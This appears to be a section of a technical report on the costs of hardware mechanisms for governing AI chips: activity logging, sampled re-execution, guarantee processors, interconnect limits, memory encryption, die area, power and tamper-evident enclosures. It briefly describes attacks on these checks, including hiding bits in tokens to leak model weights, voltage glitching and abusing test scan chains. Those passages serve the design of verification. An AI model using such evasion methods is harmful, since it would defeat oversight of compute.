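The simplest log lists the kernels that each GPU runs. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and logs 1 kilobyte for each, so 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 gigabyte of log per second. Their kernel rate looks much too low for serving. In the vLLM test described earlier, one B200 made about 185 launches in a 4.5-millisecond decode step, or about 41,000 per second. At 1 kilobyte per launch, a single GPU would produce 41 megabytes of log per second. Most launches repeat the same sequence, so the log could store the sequence once and refer back to it, but the actual volume depends on how well this compression works.

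Another approach is to record traffic at the edge of the data centre, which adds no work for the GPUs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that hashes all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. They assume 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte package. That is 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks to store a year's output would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of the data centre.

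Packing several tokens together would reduce the volume, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but the estimate leaves out electricity, backup copies and the servers that hold the disks. Users would also wait slightly longer for replies, because the device would hold data for 10 to 100 milliseconds to stop an operator from hiding messages in the data's timing. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device.

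In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of logging inside fine-tuning jobs, recording enough information for a client to check the work later. They divided each job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. They saved the intermediate results and weights at the edges of each block and hashed them on the GPU. The table gives the overhead for 2,048 training examples.

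| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Throughput loss | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 22% | 304 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 15% | 206 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 10% | 179 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 27% | 201 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 17% | 146 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 15% | 131 GB |

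Hashing usually caused most of the delay, because training stops while the GPU computes the hashes. Larger blocks need fewer hashes. Larger models also slowed down proportionally less, so the slowdown might be smaller still for a frontier model, though Jin and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters.

These losses from detailed checking are about as large as those from training in CC mode, even though the GPUs did not have to keep anything secret. Storage is also a problem, because even with the largest blocks, the Qwen job produced 1.4 gigabytes of records per second, which would add up to about 120 terabytes a day.

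### Re-running samples of declared work

Hashes show that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true in the first place. To find that out, a verifier can repeat some of the work and compare the results. The verifier chooses the samples after receiving the hashes, so a cheat cannot know which records to keep honest. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

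1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks would detect the false reporting with 96% confidence. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the cluster, so the relative overhead of sampling falls as clusters grow.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many records a cheating company has to falsify. In Jin and colleagues' calculations for Llama, checking 5% of the blocks gave an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps. The client had to check half the blocks for an even chance of catching one that secretly altered 10% of the weights in a single step. A hidden frontier training run would take up a large share of a cluster's time, so detecting it should be closer to the first case.

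Jin and colleagues re-ran blocks inside a TEE on a CPU, which is slow. With the middle block size, each Llama block took 48 seconds to check. A 5% sample is about seven blocks, so checking them one after another would take over five minutes for a job that took 76 seconds to run. The checks can run in parallel and do not occupy the GPUs.

Repeating 1% of a workload to check it should take roughly 1% as much computing as the original, if the hardware is similar. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries would need a data centre that both sides trust (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also expect this kind of check to require separate trusted clusters (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*). The developer's own machines would then lose little speed, and most of the cost would come from building and guarding the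 trusted facilities.

Repeating a calculation on a GPU does not always give exactly the same answer, because the order of additions affects rounding. *OVIG* (2026) says that exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training and that making training reproducible can raise its cost. It proposes comparing gradients and tolerating small differences instead.

Cankaya and colleagues are more hopeful about inference. They note that many serving programs already give identical results if the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released kernels whose results stay reproducible when the batch changes, with "supposedly minimal performance overhead".

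Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token and still pass a replay check that tolerates differences. At that rate, a busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Jin and colleagues found that with 16-bit numbers, rounding differences in inference can be large enough to hide tampering, so they recommend at least 32 bits. Serving software normally uses 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so following this advice could slow serving more than the hashing does.

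### A guarantee processor in the path of all traffic

Petrie and Aarne propose placing the guarantee processor directly on the accelerator's data path, an arrangement they call an "interlock". All data and instructions would have to pass it, so inspectors would not need to trust the accelerator itself. The amount of traffic depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much arithmetic it would take to encrypt each kind of traffic on an H100, assuming 75 operations per byte and a chip that performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second:

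| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of the H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |

For NVLink, the calculation is 900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3%. The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly repeats the GPU memory bandwidth, but its result is consistent with 128 gigabytes per second.

These percentages measure how much computing the encryption needs, not how much it would slow a job. In CC mode, the fixed delay on small exchanges between GPUs seems to have little to do with the cipher.

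Whether an interlock is practical could easily depend on the delay it adds. A 60-layer model split by tensor parallelism needs about 120 exchanges per token. If an interlock added 1 microsecond to each exchange, a 6-millisecond decode step would take 2% longer, and if it added 10 microseconds, the step would take 20% longer.

Petrie and Aarne think that encryption hardware could add almost no delay, because most of the cipher's work can be done before the data arrives. An interlock that also inspects the data would take longer. In their FLOP-counting design, incoming data sometimes has to wait for an outgoing stream to finish. Ansari calls the resulting slowdown an open engineering question. It is the largest unknown among these mechanisms, because it would affect every transfer and could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to prohibitive. The interlock would also need upgrades to keep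 up with faster accelerators.

Encryption also prevents switches from adding up partial results unless they can decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne would give the switches the same protected hardware, so that they could decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result. Without that hardware, accelerators would lose the switches' help with these additions, as Blackwell GPUs do in CC mode.

Some designs have lower overhead but check less. An interlock in the network card would handle only the traffic between servers and miss what GPUs exchange over NVLink. Petrie and Aarne also suggest authenticating a random selection of data blocks. Checking one block in 100 would need about a hundredth of the cryptographic work, but the data would stay readable and some tampering would go undetected.

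In *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025), Petrie proposes another approach, a small chip underneath the memory stacks that observes memory traffic and re-checks random parts of the computation. Because the chip doesn't block the traffic, in principle it need not delay the GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor would need 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to double-check one of its 192 processing units.

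### Limits on communication between chips

Interconnect limits are designed to slow some work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text that the chips generate, but not the gradients they would need to exchange in a larger training run.

Limiting a group of 128 chips to about 51 megabytes per second of outgoing traffic would leave ordinary text serving at full speed but make conventional training across groups impractically slow. Serving uses that much bandwidth when each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second at 200 bytes per token. The 41-billion-parameter model in Asad and Grunseid's tests would have to exchange about 164 gigabytes of gradients with other groups at every training step. That would take 53 minutes under the limit, while a training step on their server took 14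 seconds.

A looser limit might achieve very little. Ansari describes a proposal to keep communication outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to each chip separately, 128 chips could together move nearly 128 gigabytes per second and finish the same exchange in about 1.3 seconds.

A strict limit would also slow some legitimate work. Loading a one-terabyte model at 51 megabytes per second would take more than five hours, unless the limit applied only to outgoing data. The limit would also slow large scientific simulations and services that pass the KV cache between groups of servers. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. New training methods need less communication, and Ansari notes that startups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion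 parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Regulators would therefore probably have to tighten the limit over time, which would slow more legitimate users.

### Encrypting GPU memory

A mechanism that had to withstand attacks by a state with physical possession of the chips might need to encrypt GPU memory. CC mode doesn't do this, on the assumption that the memory is safe from tapping. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 11% of an H100's arithmetic gives a rough idea of the computation needed for the encryption itself, but protected memory also needs extra storage and extra reads.

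*LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) traces these overheads to the traditional design of memory protection, in which every small line of memory has its own counter and authentication code, and a tree of further codes protects them against tampering. Intel's SGX, an older TEE for CPUs, reserves 25% of its protected memory for this information. The same share of a B200's memory would be about 46 gigabytes. The chip would also have to read some of this information along with the data, which would slow decode in particular, because decode spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

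Intel's TDX uses a lighter method. It encrypts the CPU's memory without storing a counter for each line, which saves space, but this encryption alone cannot detect when an attacker restores old data. The overhead therefore depends on whether a regulator wants only to stop people from reading the memory or also to stop them from changing it, for example to reset a FLOP count.

Giving up the assumption that GPU memory is safe could also rule out some ways of making CC mode faster. Yang and Jog's own design keeps encryption counters for CPU–GPU transfers in GPU memory and depends on nobody being able to tamper with them. In simulation, programs that use unified memory ran 2.2 times as fast on average with this design as in ordinary CC mode.

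## Die area and power

A circuit's die area is the amount of silicon surface it occupies, usually measured in square millimetres. Nobody has yet built an accelerator with security blocks or a guarantee processor, so figures for their area and power are estimates.

### What a square millimetre costs

An H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. Factories print these dies on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, and about 63 fit on each wafer. Wafer prices are private, but if a wafer costs $20,000, each die costs about $317, or 39 cents per square millimetre. Both figures are proportional to the wafer price.

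Yield, the share of dies that work well enough to sell, also affects the cost. In a simple model, the chance that a region of silicon has no defects is

e^(−*DA*),

where *A* is its area and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, another assumed figure, 4 square millimetres of added circuits would ruin about 0.4% of dies that would otherwise have been sold.

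GPU makers can sell many flawed dies by disabling the faulty part. An off-switch could make this harder, because an attacker might use the factory's method for bypassing a faulty security block to bypass a working one. The problem is smaller if each security block sits inside a processing unit that the factory can disable as a whole.

The third way to price die area is by the value of the computing circuits it displaces. Chipmaking machines can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, so a large GPU die has little room to grow. The H100 has about 44 square millimetres left, which is enough for the circuits discussed here, but a designer could use that space for more computing instead. If a GPU sells for $30,000 and its value is proportional to its computing circuits, giving up 1% of them costs $300. The loss would be smaller for buyers who mostly serve models, since decode often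 depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

The table shows all three methods applied to 0.5% and 1% of an H100's die area. The second row assumes that 70% of dies are good enough to sell.

| Way of pricing | 0.5% of the die (4.1 mm²) | 1% of the die (8.1 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wafer price | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Wafer price and yield | About $4 | About $8 |
| Displaced computing circuits | About $150 | About $300 |

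A Blackwell GPU has two dies of roughly this size, which would double the figures in the first two rows. The choice of method affects the cost estimate far more than the exact wafer price does. A vendor with spare room on the die would pay a few dollars per chip, while one that had to remove computing circuits could lose a hundred times as much in sales value.

### Petrie's security block

The 0.5% figure comes from Petrie's off-switch design. Each security block in the design generates random numbers, checks licences and counts down the allowance, and also contains some logic that the chip needs in order to work. This logic can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address.

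The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks impractical, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. Petrie notes that the most common tools for editing circuits, which use beams of gallium ions, are too coarse for features on chips made with processes below 7 nanometres.

Almost all of a block's area goes to checking signatures. Petrie puts the signature circuit at about 9,000 gates and the random number generator at under 100. At four transistors per gate, a block has about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the calculation is

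10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%.

The 9,000 gates come from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, a 2011 paper by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter of Graz University of Technology. Their processor has 8,958 gates but performs only point multiplication, the main calculation in elliptic curve cryptography. A circuit that checks signatures must also hash the message and do further arithmetic.

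The same researchers designed complete signature checkers, which were much larger. Wenger and Hutter (2011) compared processors based on two kinds of arithmetic in *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*. The table shows their gate counts as shares of the H100's transistors, calculated using Petrie's method.

| Circuit in each block | Gates | Share of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks |
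|---|---|---|
| Point multiplication, 163-bit | 8,958 | 0.45% |
| Point multiplication, 191-bit | 9,301 | 0.47% |
| Full signature check, 192-bit | 15,747 | 0.79% |
| Full signature check, 191-bit | 16,618 | 0.83% |

Petrie's broader claim that the blocks would take less than 1% still holds for these circuits, but only narrowly. At 20,000 gates each, 10,000 blocks would use 1% of the H100's transistors. Signatures of this kind now usually use 256-bit keys, which need more memory and a longer program. The processors also use SHA-1, a hash function that is no longer safe for signatures.

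A designer could save area by using fewer blocks, and 1,000 of them would need a tenth of the transistors. Sharing the stored program between blocks would also save area, because it takes up nearly half of the 192-bit checker. However, an attacker who altered a shared program could defeat every block that used it.

### Why transistor share is not area share

An H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, but the density varies across the die. On-chip memory packs transistors tightly, while control logic needs more space for its wiring. If security blocks had half the average density, 0.8% of the transistors would take up 1.6% of the area.

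Petrie's transistor count also covers only the blocks, not the wiring needed to collect random numbers from 10,000 places on the chip and return a licence to each. Petrie suggests that a small processor already on the chip could manage this traffic, which would save some logic but not the wires. The count also excludes the gaps that layout software leaves between circuits for wires.

Timing constraints can also add area. A signal must pass through each stage of logic within one clock cycle, and an extra check lengthens its path. Where signals have no time to spare, designers might need larger, faster transistors or an extra stage. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design even if they take up little area.

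Factories usually test a chip by linking its storage elements into chains, so that a machine can load values and read them back. An attacker with access to these chains could write a huge allowance into a security block. To prevent this, designers could lock the chains permanently after testing or have the blocks test themselves, but either solution needs extra circuits.

The blocks would also be larger with some of the defences Petrie suggests, such as duplicate allowance counters, detectors for sudden voltage changes, and signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. With all these additions, a more cautious estimate for 10,000 blocks is 1 to 2% of an H100's die, rather than 0.5%. The same blocks would take up roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of the area of a Blackwell GPU, which has 208 billion transistors.

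### An implausible figure for AES

Petrie also proposes some blocks that use AES with a secret key instead of public-key signatures, to protect against quantum computers. Side-channel attacks work out a key from clues such as a circuit's power use. According to Petrie, an AES core that resists these attacks occupies 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. Petrie concludes from this that tens of thousands of AES blocks would fit in less than 1% of a modern accelerator's die.

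The 20-square-micrometre figure is too small by a factor of at least 100. Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which reports a protected AES circuit at least 55% smaller than the best earlier design. A saving of that size could not bring an AES core near 20 square micrometres. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gates even for an unprotected core, which they believed was the smallest reported at the time.

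Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues at Intel (2015) later built a smaller encryption core, described in *340 mV–1.1 V, 289 Gbps/W, 2090-Gate NanoAES Hardware Accelerator*, that fits 1,947 gates into 2,200 square micrometres with a 22-nanometre process. At that density, 20 square micrometres would hold about 18 gates, and gates made at 40 nanometres are larger. Petrie's figure probably uses the wrong units.

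Petrie's conclusion could still be right for about 10,000 blocks. At 2,400 gates each, they would account for only 0.12% of an H100's transistors. Protection against side-channel attacks would increase that share. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* notes that the conventional method of protection more than doubles the area of the S-boxes, the parts of AES that substitute one value for another.

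Existing protected AES cores are larger than Petrie's plan allows. The core in Kumar, Suresh and colleagues' *A 4900-μm2 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS* (2020) occupies 4,900 square micrometres. To fit 10,000 blocks into 1% of an H100's die, each could be no larger than 814 square micrometres, a sixth of that size. The H100's newer process would provide much of the reduction, and a licence checker could be slower and smaller than an 839-megabit-per-second engine. Fitting 20,000 or 30,000 protected blocks into the same area looks much harder.

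Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, tiny elements that a factory can program once, and a valid licence must reveal the right bits. With 10,000 blocks, a chip would need 100 million antifuses. Petrie does not estimate how much area they would occupy.

### Circuits that engineers have already built

A root of trust is a small circuit that checks a chip's firmware at startup and lets others verify it. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced an open design called Caliptra in 2022, and Nvidia joined later. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis (*Caliptra*) that the circuit takes up well under 1 square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class process. That is less than 0.12% of an H100's die area, or under 40 cents of silicon at the assumed wafer price.

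Caliptra contains its own processor core, permanent memory and cryptographic circuits, which makes it a useful comparison for a simple licence checker. Its designers kept it small by leaving firmware updates and recovery to other parts of the chip. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would occupy at least four times as much area as Caliptra, and possibly more than 15 times. Using many blocks protects against physical attack, because if a chip had only one root of trust, an attacker who defeated it could defeat the whole licence system.

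Ansari notes that Caliptra and OpenTitan, both open designs, are also candidates for the core of a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne favour a separate open-source block on the die, which outsiders could audit without seeing the rest of the chip. This block would take up more area than Caliptra alone if it also had to inspect the accelerator's traffic.

Encryption circuits can need far more area than a root of trust, because they have to encrypt data as fast as the chip transfers it. Mathew and colleagues' engine encrypts 432 megabits per second. The table shows how many copies of it would be needed to encrypt each type of H100 traffic at the bandwidths given earlier.

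| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Engines needed | Area at 22 nm | Share of an 814 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 2,400 | 5 mm² | 0.6% |
| NVLink | 900 | 16,700 | 37 mm² | 4.5% |
| GPU memory | 3,000 | 55,600 | 122 mm² | 15% |

A modern chip would need less area than this, because the H100's process is several generations newer and Intel designed this engine to be small rather than to encrypt as much as possible per square millimetre. If these differences together shrank the circuits to a fifth of the size, memory encryption would still take up about 3% of the die. That figure is higher than most estimates for the off-switch, and it excludes the circuits that would detect tampering.

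### New silicon and silicon already paid for

Commercial chips already include some of this circuitry. Blackwell GPUs have a factory-installed signing key, security processors, and circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. Using these for governance adds no silicon, although it may require new firmware. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in the processors they buy for their data centres, so chips may include it for commercial reasons too.

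| Mechanism | Circuits already in recent Nvidia GPUs | New die area |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signing key and security processors | None |
| Location pings | Signing key and communication hardware | None if firmware can do the job |
| Licensing in firmware | Security processors | Little or none |
| Metering with existing counters | Performance counters | A small amount of logic to enforce a maximum |
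| Licensing with 10,000 security blocks | Perhaps a processor to handle messages | About 0.5 to 2% of an H100's die |
| Guarantee processor on the die | Little that outsiders could audit | Under 1 mm² for a root of trust, plus circuits to handle traffic |
| GPU memory encryption | None for this purpose | Perhaps several per cent |

The mechanisms that need no new silicon are also the easiest for a determined owner to attack. For example, Petrie and Aarne describe how a brief change in voltage at the right moment can make some chips accept unauthorised firmware. The extra die area is therefore mostly for resisting attacks by an owner with physical access to the chip. A government that only wanted to deter ordinary smugglers might not need the extra area.

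A guarantee processor on a separate chip would take up no space on the accelerator's die, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the accelerator. The prices per square millimetre do not include the one-off costs of designing new circuits and the masks that print them.

### Power draw and energy per token

Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode did not raise a B200's power draw. In their single-GPU serving tests, it fell by 2 to 21%. They conclude that energy use is "unaffected, and in some cases lower", but that does not follow, because a slower GPU takes longer to finish the same work. The energy for each token is

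energy per token = power / tokens per second.

The result depends on whether power falls by as much as throughput. It usually falls by less, because a waiting GPU still draws power for its memory, clock and transistor leakage. The table applies the formula to two models. Only the 8-billion-parameter model normally relied on overlapping copies, so it lost far more speed in CC mode than the other.

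| Model | Requests at once | Power, CC off and on | Tokens per second, CC off and on | Joules per token, CC off and on | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 16 | 577 W, 545 W | 1,195, 1,161 | 0.483, 0.469 | −3% |
| 120 billion parameters | 32 | 686 W, 672 W | 1,930, 1,884 | 0.355, 0.357 | +0.4% |
| 120 billion parameters | 64 | 728 W, 712 W | 2,637, 2,592 | 0.276, 0.275 | −0.5% |
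| 8 billion parameters | 64 | 687 W, 543 W | 11,137, 6,805 | 0.062, 0.080 | +29% |

The 8-billion-parameter model would use an extra 0.005 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, costing about 0.04 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra GPUs needed to make up for the lost throughput would cost far more.

Energy use matters more at a data centre that cannot get more electricity. If such a site used all its power for GPUs serving this model, it would produce about 23% fewer tokens with CC mode on, even after adding GPUs to use the power saved. Many operators reserve electricity for a GPU's maximum draw rather than its average, so the lower average would not let them add GPUs.

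The 29% figure covers only the GPU. The CPU, fans and network cards also draw power during the extra time. If they used a steady 300 watts per GPU, the energy per token for the whole server would rise by about 40%. The CPU also does more encryption in CC mode, so its power draw might not be steady.

On a single GPU, the software fixes that restore throughput should also remove most of the extra energy per token. The measurements above are weak evidence about servers that split a model across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that patched multi-GPU servers kept their GPUs busier in CC mode, even when throughput was lower, so energy per token could rise in those servers even with well-adapted software. They give no power readings for them.

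### Circuits that stay on

A governance circuit might use power even when it has nothing to check. OpenTitan's Darjeeling, a root of trust meant to be built into larger chips, supports only light sleep, and the whole block is expected to stay on, according to its datasheet. Petrie's security blocks would have a similar constraint, since their allowance resets to zero when they lose power. A designer might be able to switch off the signature checker between renewals and keep only the allowance counter running, but the power switch would give attackers another target.

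Checking licences would use almost no energy. Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit circuit uses 57 microjoules per signature with an old 130-nanometre process. If 10,000 blocks each checked two signatures a day, they would use about 1.1 joules, which a GPU drawing 687 watts consumes in under 2 milliseconds. The checks should be staggered, though, because 10,000 of these circuits running at once at 1 gigahertz would together draw about 400 watts for 1.4 milliseconds. A newer process would also reduce that peak. Petrie already recommends random timing as a defence against attacks.

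Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle, probably matters more. Mathew and colleagues' AES engine leaked 500 microwatts at room temperature, so 10,000 of them would leak 5 watts, about 0.7% of the B200's 687 watts. Over five years, this leakage would use about 220 kilowatt-hours and cost $18 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the estimated manufacturing cost of 1% of an H100's die.

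This leakage estimate could be too low, because a signature checker has about eight times as many gates as the AES engine and hot chips leak more than cool ones. It could also be too high, because a licence checker does not have to be fast, so designers can use transistors that leak less. Another way to estimate the power is to assume that security blocks use as much per square millimetre as the rest of the chip. Blocks covering 1% of a 700-watt H100 would then draw 7 watts.

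The allowance counters' power use is harder to estimate. Each counter could change as often as once per clock tick, and thousands of counters updating that often might use more power than all the signature checks. Counting operations in groups would reduce their power use but make control less precise. Petrie gives no power estimate for the counters or for the blocks as a whole.

Memory encryption would probably need the most power, because it would run whenever the GPU read or wrote data. At its most efficient setting, Mathew and colleagues' engine encrypts 289 gigabits per second for each watt. Encrypting 3,000 gigabytes per second at that rate would take 83 watts, about 12% of an H100's 700 watts. At the faster setting used in the table of encryption areas, it would take more than the H100's entire 700 watts. A modern process should reduce both figures considerably, but nobody has published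 a measurement for an AI accelerator.

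## Extra parts, tamper-evident enclosures and one-off engineering

Putting a guarantee processor outside the GPU die saves silicon but adds the cost of buying the processor, mounting it and sealing it in with the GPU. The extra parts add to each unit's bill of materials, and designing them adds one-off engineering costs that stay the same however many units the maker sells. These one-off costs include masks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of a chip.

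### Cost per chip

The two kinds of cost combine as

cost per chip = *b* + *E*/*n*,

where *b* is the cost of the added parts, *E* is the one-off cost and *n* is the number of chips that share it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system with a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The table uses that range and assumes $200 of added parts per chip. The high-volume maker sells 2 million chips of one design and the low-volume maker sells 20,000, which are also assumptions.

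| One-off cost | High-volume maker, per chip | Low-volume maker, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $205 | $700 |
| $100 million | $250 | $5,200 |

The more expensive programme would add 0.8% to the price of a $30,000 chip for the high-volume maker and 17% for the low-volume maker. If one-off engineering costs $100 million, it costs more than the parts for any maker that sells fewer than 500,000 chips. A small maker would probably also pay more for each part.

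Only chips that share a design count towards *n*. O'Gara and colleagues mention upgrade cycles of about two years, so a maker that redesigned the feature for each generation would have to pay for the engineering each time. They also suggest varying the design between chips, so that an attacker who defeats one cannot defeat them all, but each extra design would need its own engineering.

Sharing one design between makers lowers the cost per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A cost of $100 million spread over that many chips is about $5 each.

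### What the added parts might cost

Few of the proposals give prices. O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that the added features would not raise the price of a leading chip by a large percentage, but they give no figure. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expects the Chip Security Act's mandate to cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That estimate covers requests for information, not new hardware. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require an analysis of what chip security mechanisms might cost.

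The most useful published price is for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a mid-range FPGA costs $4,000 or less in volume. Their hashing circuits would take up about 13% of it and process 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 gigabits per second that leave their example cluster of 100,000 GPUs. In principle, one FPGA could hash all of the cluster's outgoing traffic for 4 cents or less per GPU.

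A working device would also need optical parts, memory and custom circuit boards, and a large site would spread the work over many devices. But even 1,000 FPGAs would cost only $40 per GPU, much less than the disks needed to store a year's records.

A guarantee processor would cost more, because it has to sit close to the GPUs it monitors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of a pre-Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at about $3 million, or $41,700 per GPU. The table compares this with the cost of using a $4,000 FPGA as the guarantee processor.

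| GPUs sharing one FPGA | Cost per GPU | Share of the rack's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 9.6% |
| 4 (one tray of the rack) | $1,000 | 2.4% |
| 72 (the whole rack) | $56 | 0.1% |

One FPGA for a whole rack might be too slow to double-check the GPUs' work. Petrie and Aarne want 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power for this, which is worth about $217 at the rack's price per GPU. They also describe using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that two of them agree on, so that no single manufacturer could hide a flaw in the system. That would triple the figure to about $650.

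A minimal version would cost far less. Petrie and Aarne say that existing security processors, including the type found in many laptops, could meet the basic requirements. These chips typically sell for a few dollars, but they could not inspect a GPU's traffic.

Modified network hardware would replace a part that the buyer already pays for, so the added cost is only the difference in price. The NVL72 has one network card per GPU for traffic outside the rack. If a card costs $2,000 and the modified version costs 20% more (both assumed figures), the change adds $400 per GPU, or about 1% of the rack's price. Amazon already fits its own network cards in these racks, so another company's card can work there. But Petrie and Aarne warn that large cloud companies use custom network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

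Replacing the plug-in module that manages each server would be less disruptive. Petrie and Aarne also note that each tray of an NVL72 has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free for a guarantee processor. However, neither position is on the GPU's main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed the processor false readings.

### Security modules as a price guide

Petrie and Aarne describe several sensors for detecting tampering. A wire mesh in the casing wall changes its electrical properties when somebody cuts it, and radio waves inside the casing reflect differently when somebody inserts a tool. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. Petrie and Aarne give no prices for the sensors or an enclosure.

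The closest commercial products are hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys and use them inside a protected casing. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. IBM and Private Machines sell them.

Data-centre modules usually cost thousands of dollars or more. At an assumed $10,000 each, one module per GPU would add 24% to the price of an NVL72, and one per four-GPU tray would add 6%. These figures are probably too high for the sensors and electronics alone, because the price of a security module also includes software, support, certification and profit on a product that sells in small numbers. A GPU maker would also order the parts in much larger quantities.

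The same figures could be too low for a complete enclosure, because a security module produces little heat. A card that takes all its power from a PCIe slot can draw at most 75 watts, while a B200 GPU can draw 1,200. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, so adapting that protection to AI hardware may take substantial work.

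Some buyers may need protective racks even without governance mechanisms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models from state-backed attackers, requires shielded racks for some systems that hold model weights. The shielding stops electromagnetic signals from leaking out, and a maker could perhaps add tamper sensors to the same casing. Petrie and Aarne also expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware to protect their models, in which case governance programs would not have to fund all of the development.

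### Cooling and repair

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it, while a tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt to open it and erases keys or destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could be simpler and faster to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. A tamper-responsive enclosure needs power even when the GPU is off, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest it might need power during shipping too.

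A casing can avoid the battery if the chip measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the casing's wall and calculates its secret key from them. Cutting the mesh then destroys the key. But this calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the casing also has powered sensors.

Every enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, pipes can pass through the enclosure wall, or a sealed loop inside can transfer heat to a second loop outside. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If poorer cooling made a GPU run 1% slower, the lost computing would be worth about $400 at the rack's price per GPU, which may be more than the enclosure costs.

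Repairs are a larger problem for enclosures that hold many GPUs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of them to hardware, which is one hardware fault per 65,000 GPU-hours. The table applies this rate to different enclosures.

| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Average time between hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | 7.4 years |
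| Tray of an NVL72 | 4 | 1.9 years |
| Ordinary AI server | 8 | 11 months |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 38 days |

At that rate, a rack would have about 39 hardware faults in four years. A restart would presumably clear many of them. If one fault in ten disabled a GPU for good, a permanently sealed rack would need about four spare GPUs, which would add 5.6% to its price.

Only part of that is an extra cost, because ordinary owners also replace failed GPUs. But they can wait until a GPU fails, and can sometimes fix the machine by replacing a cheaper part. Spare GPUs also work better in some systems than in others. Petrie and Aarne note that the NVL72 connects its GPUs through central switches, so it can work around a failed one more easily than Google's chips, which pass data along a grid.

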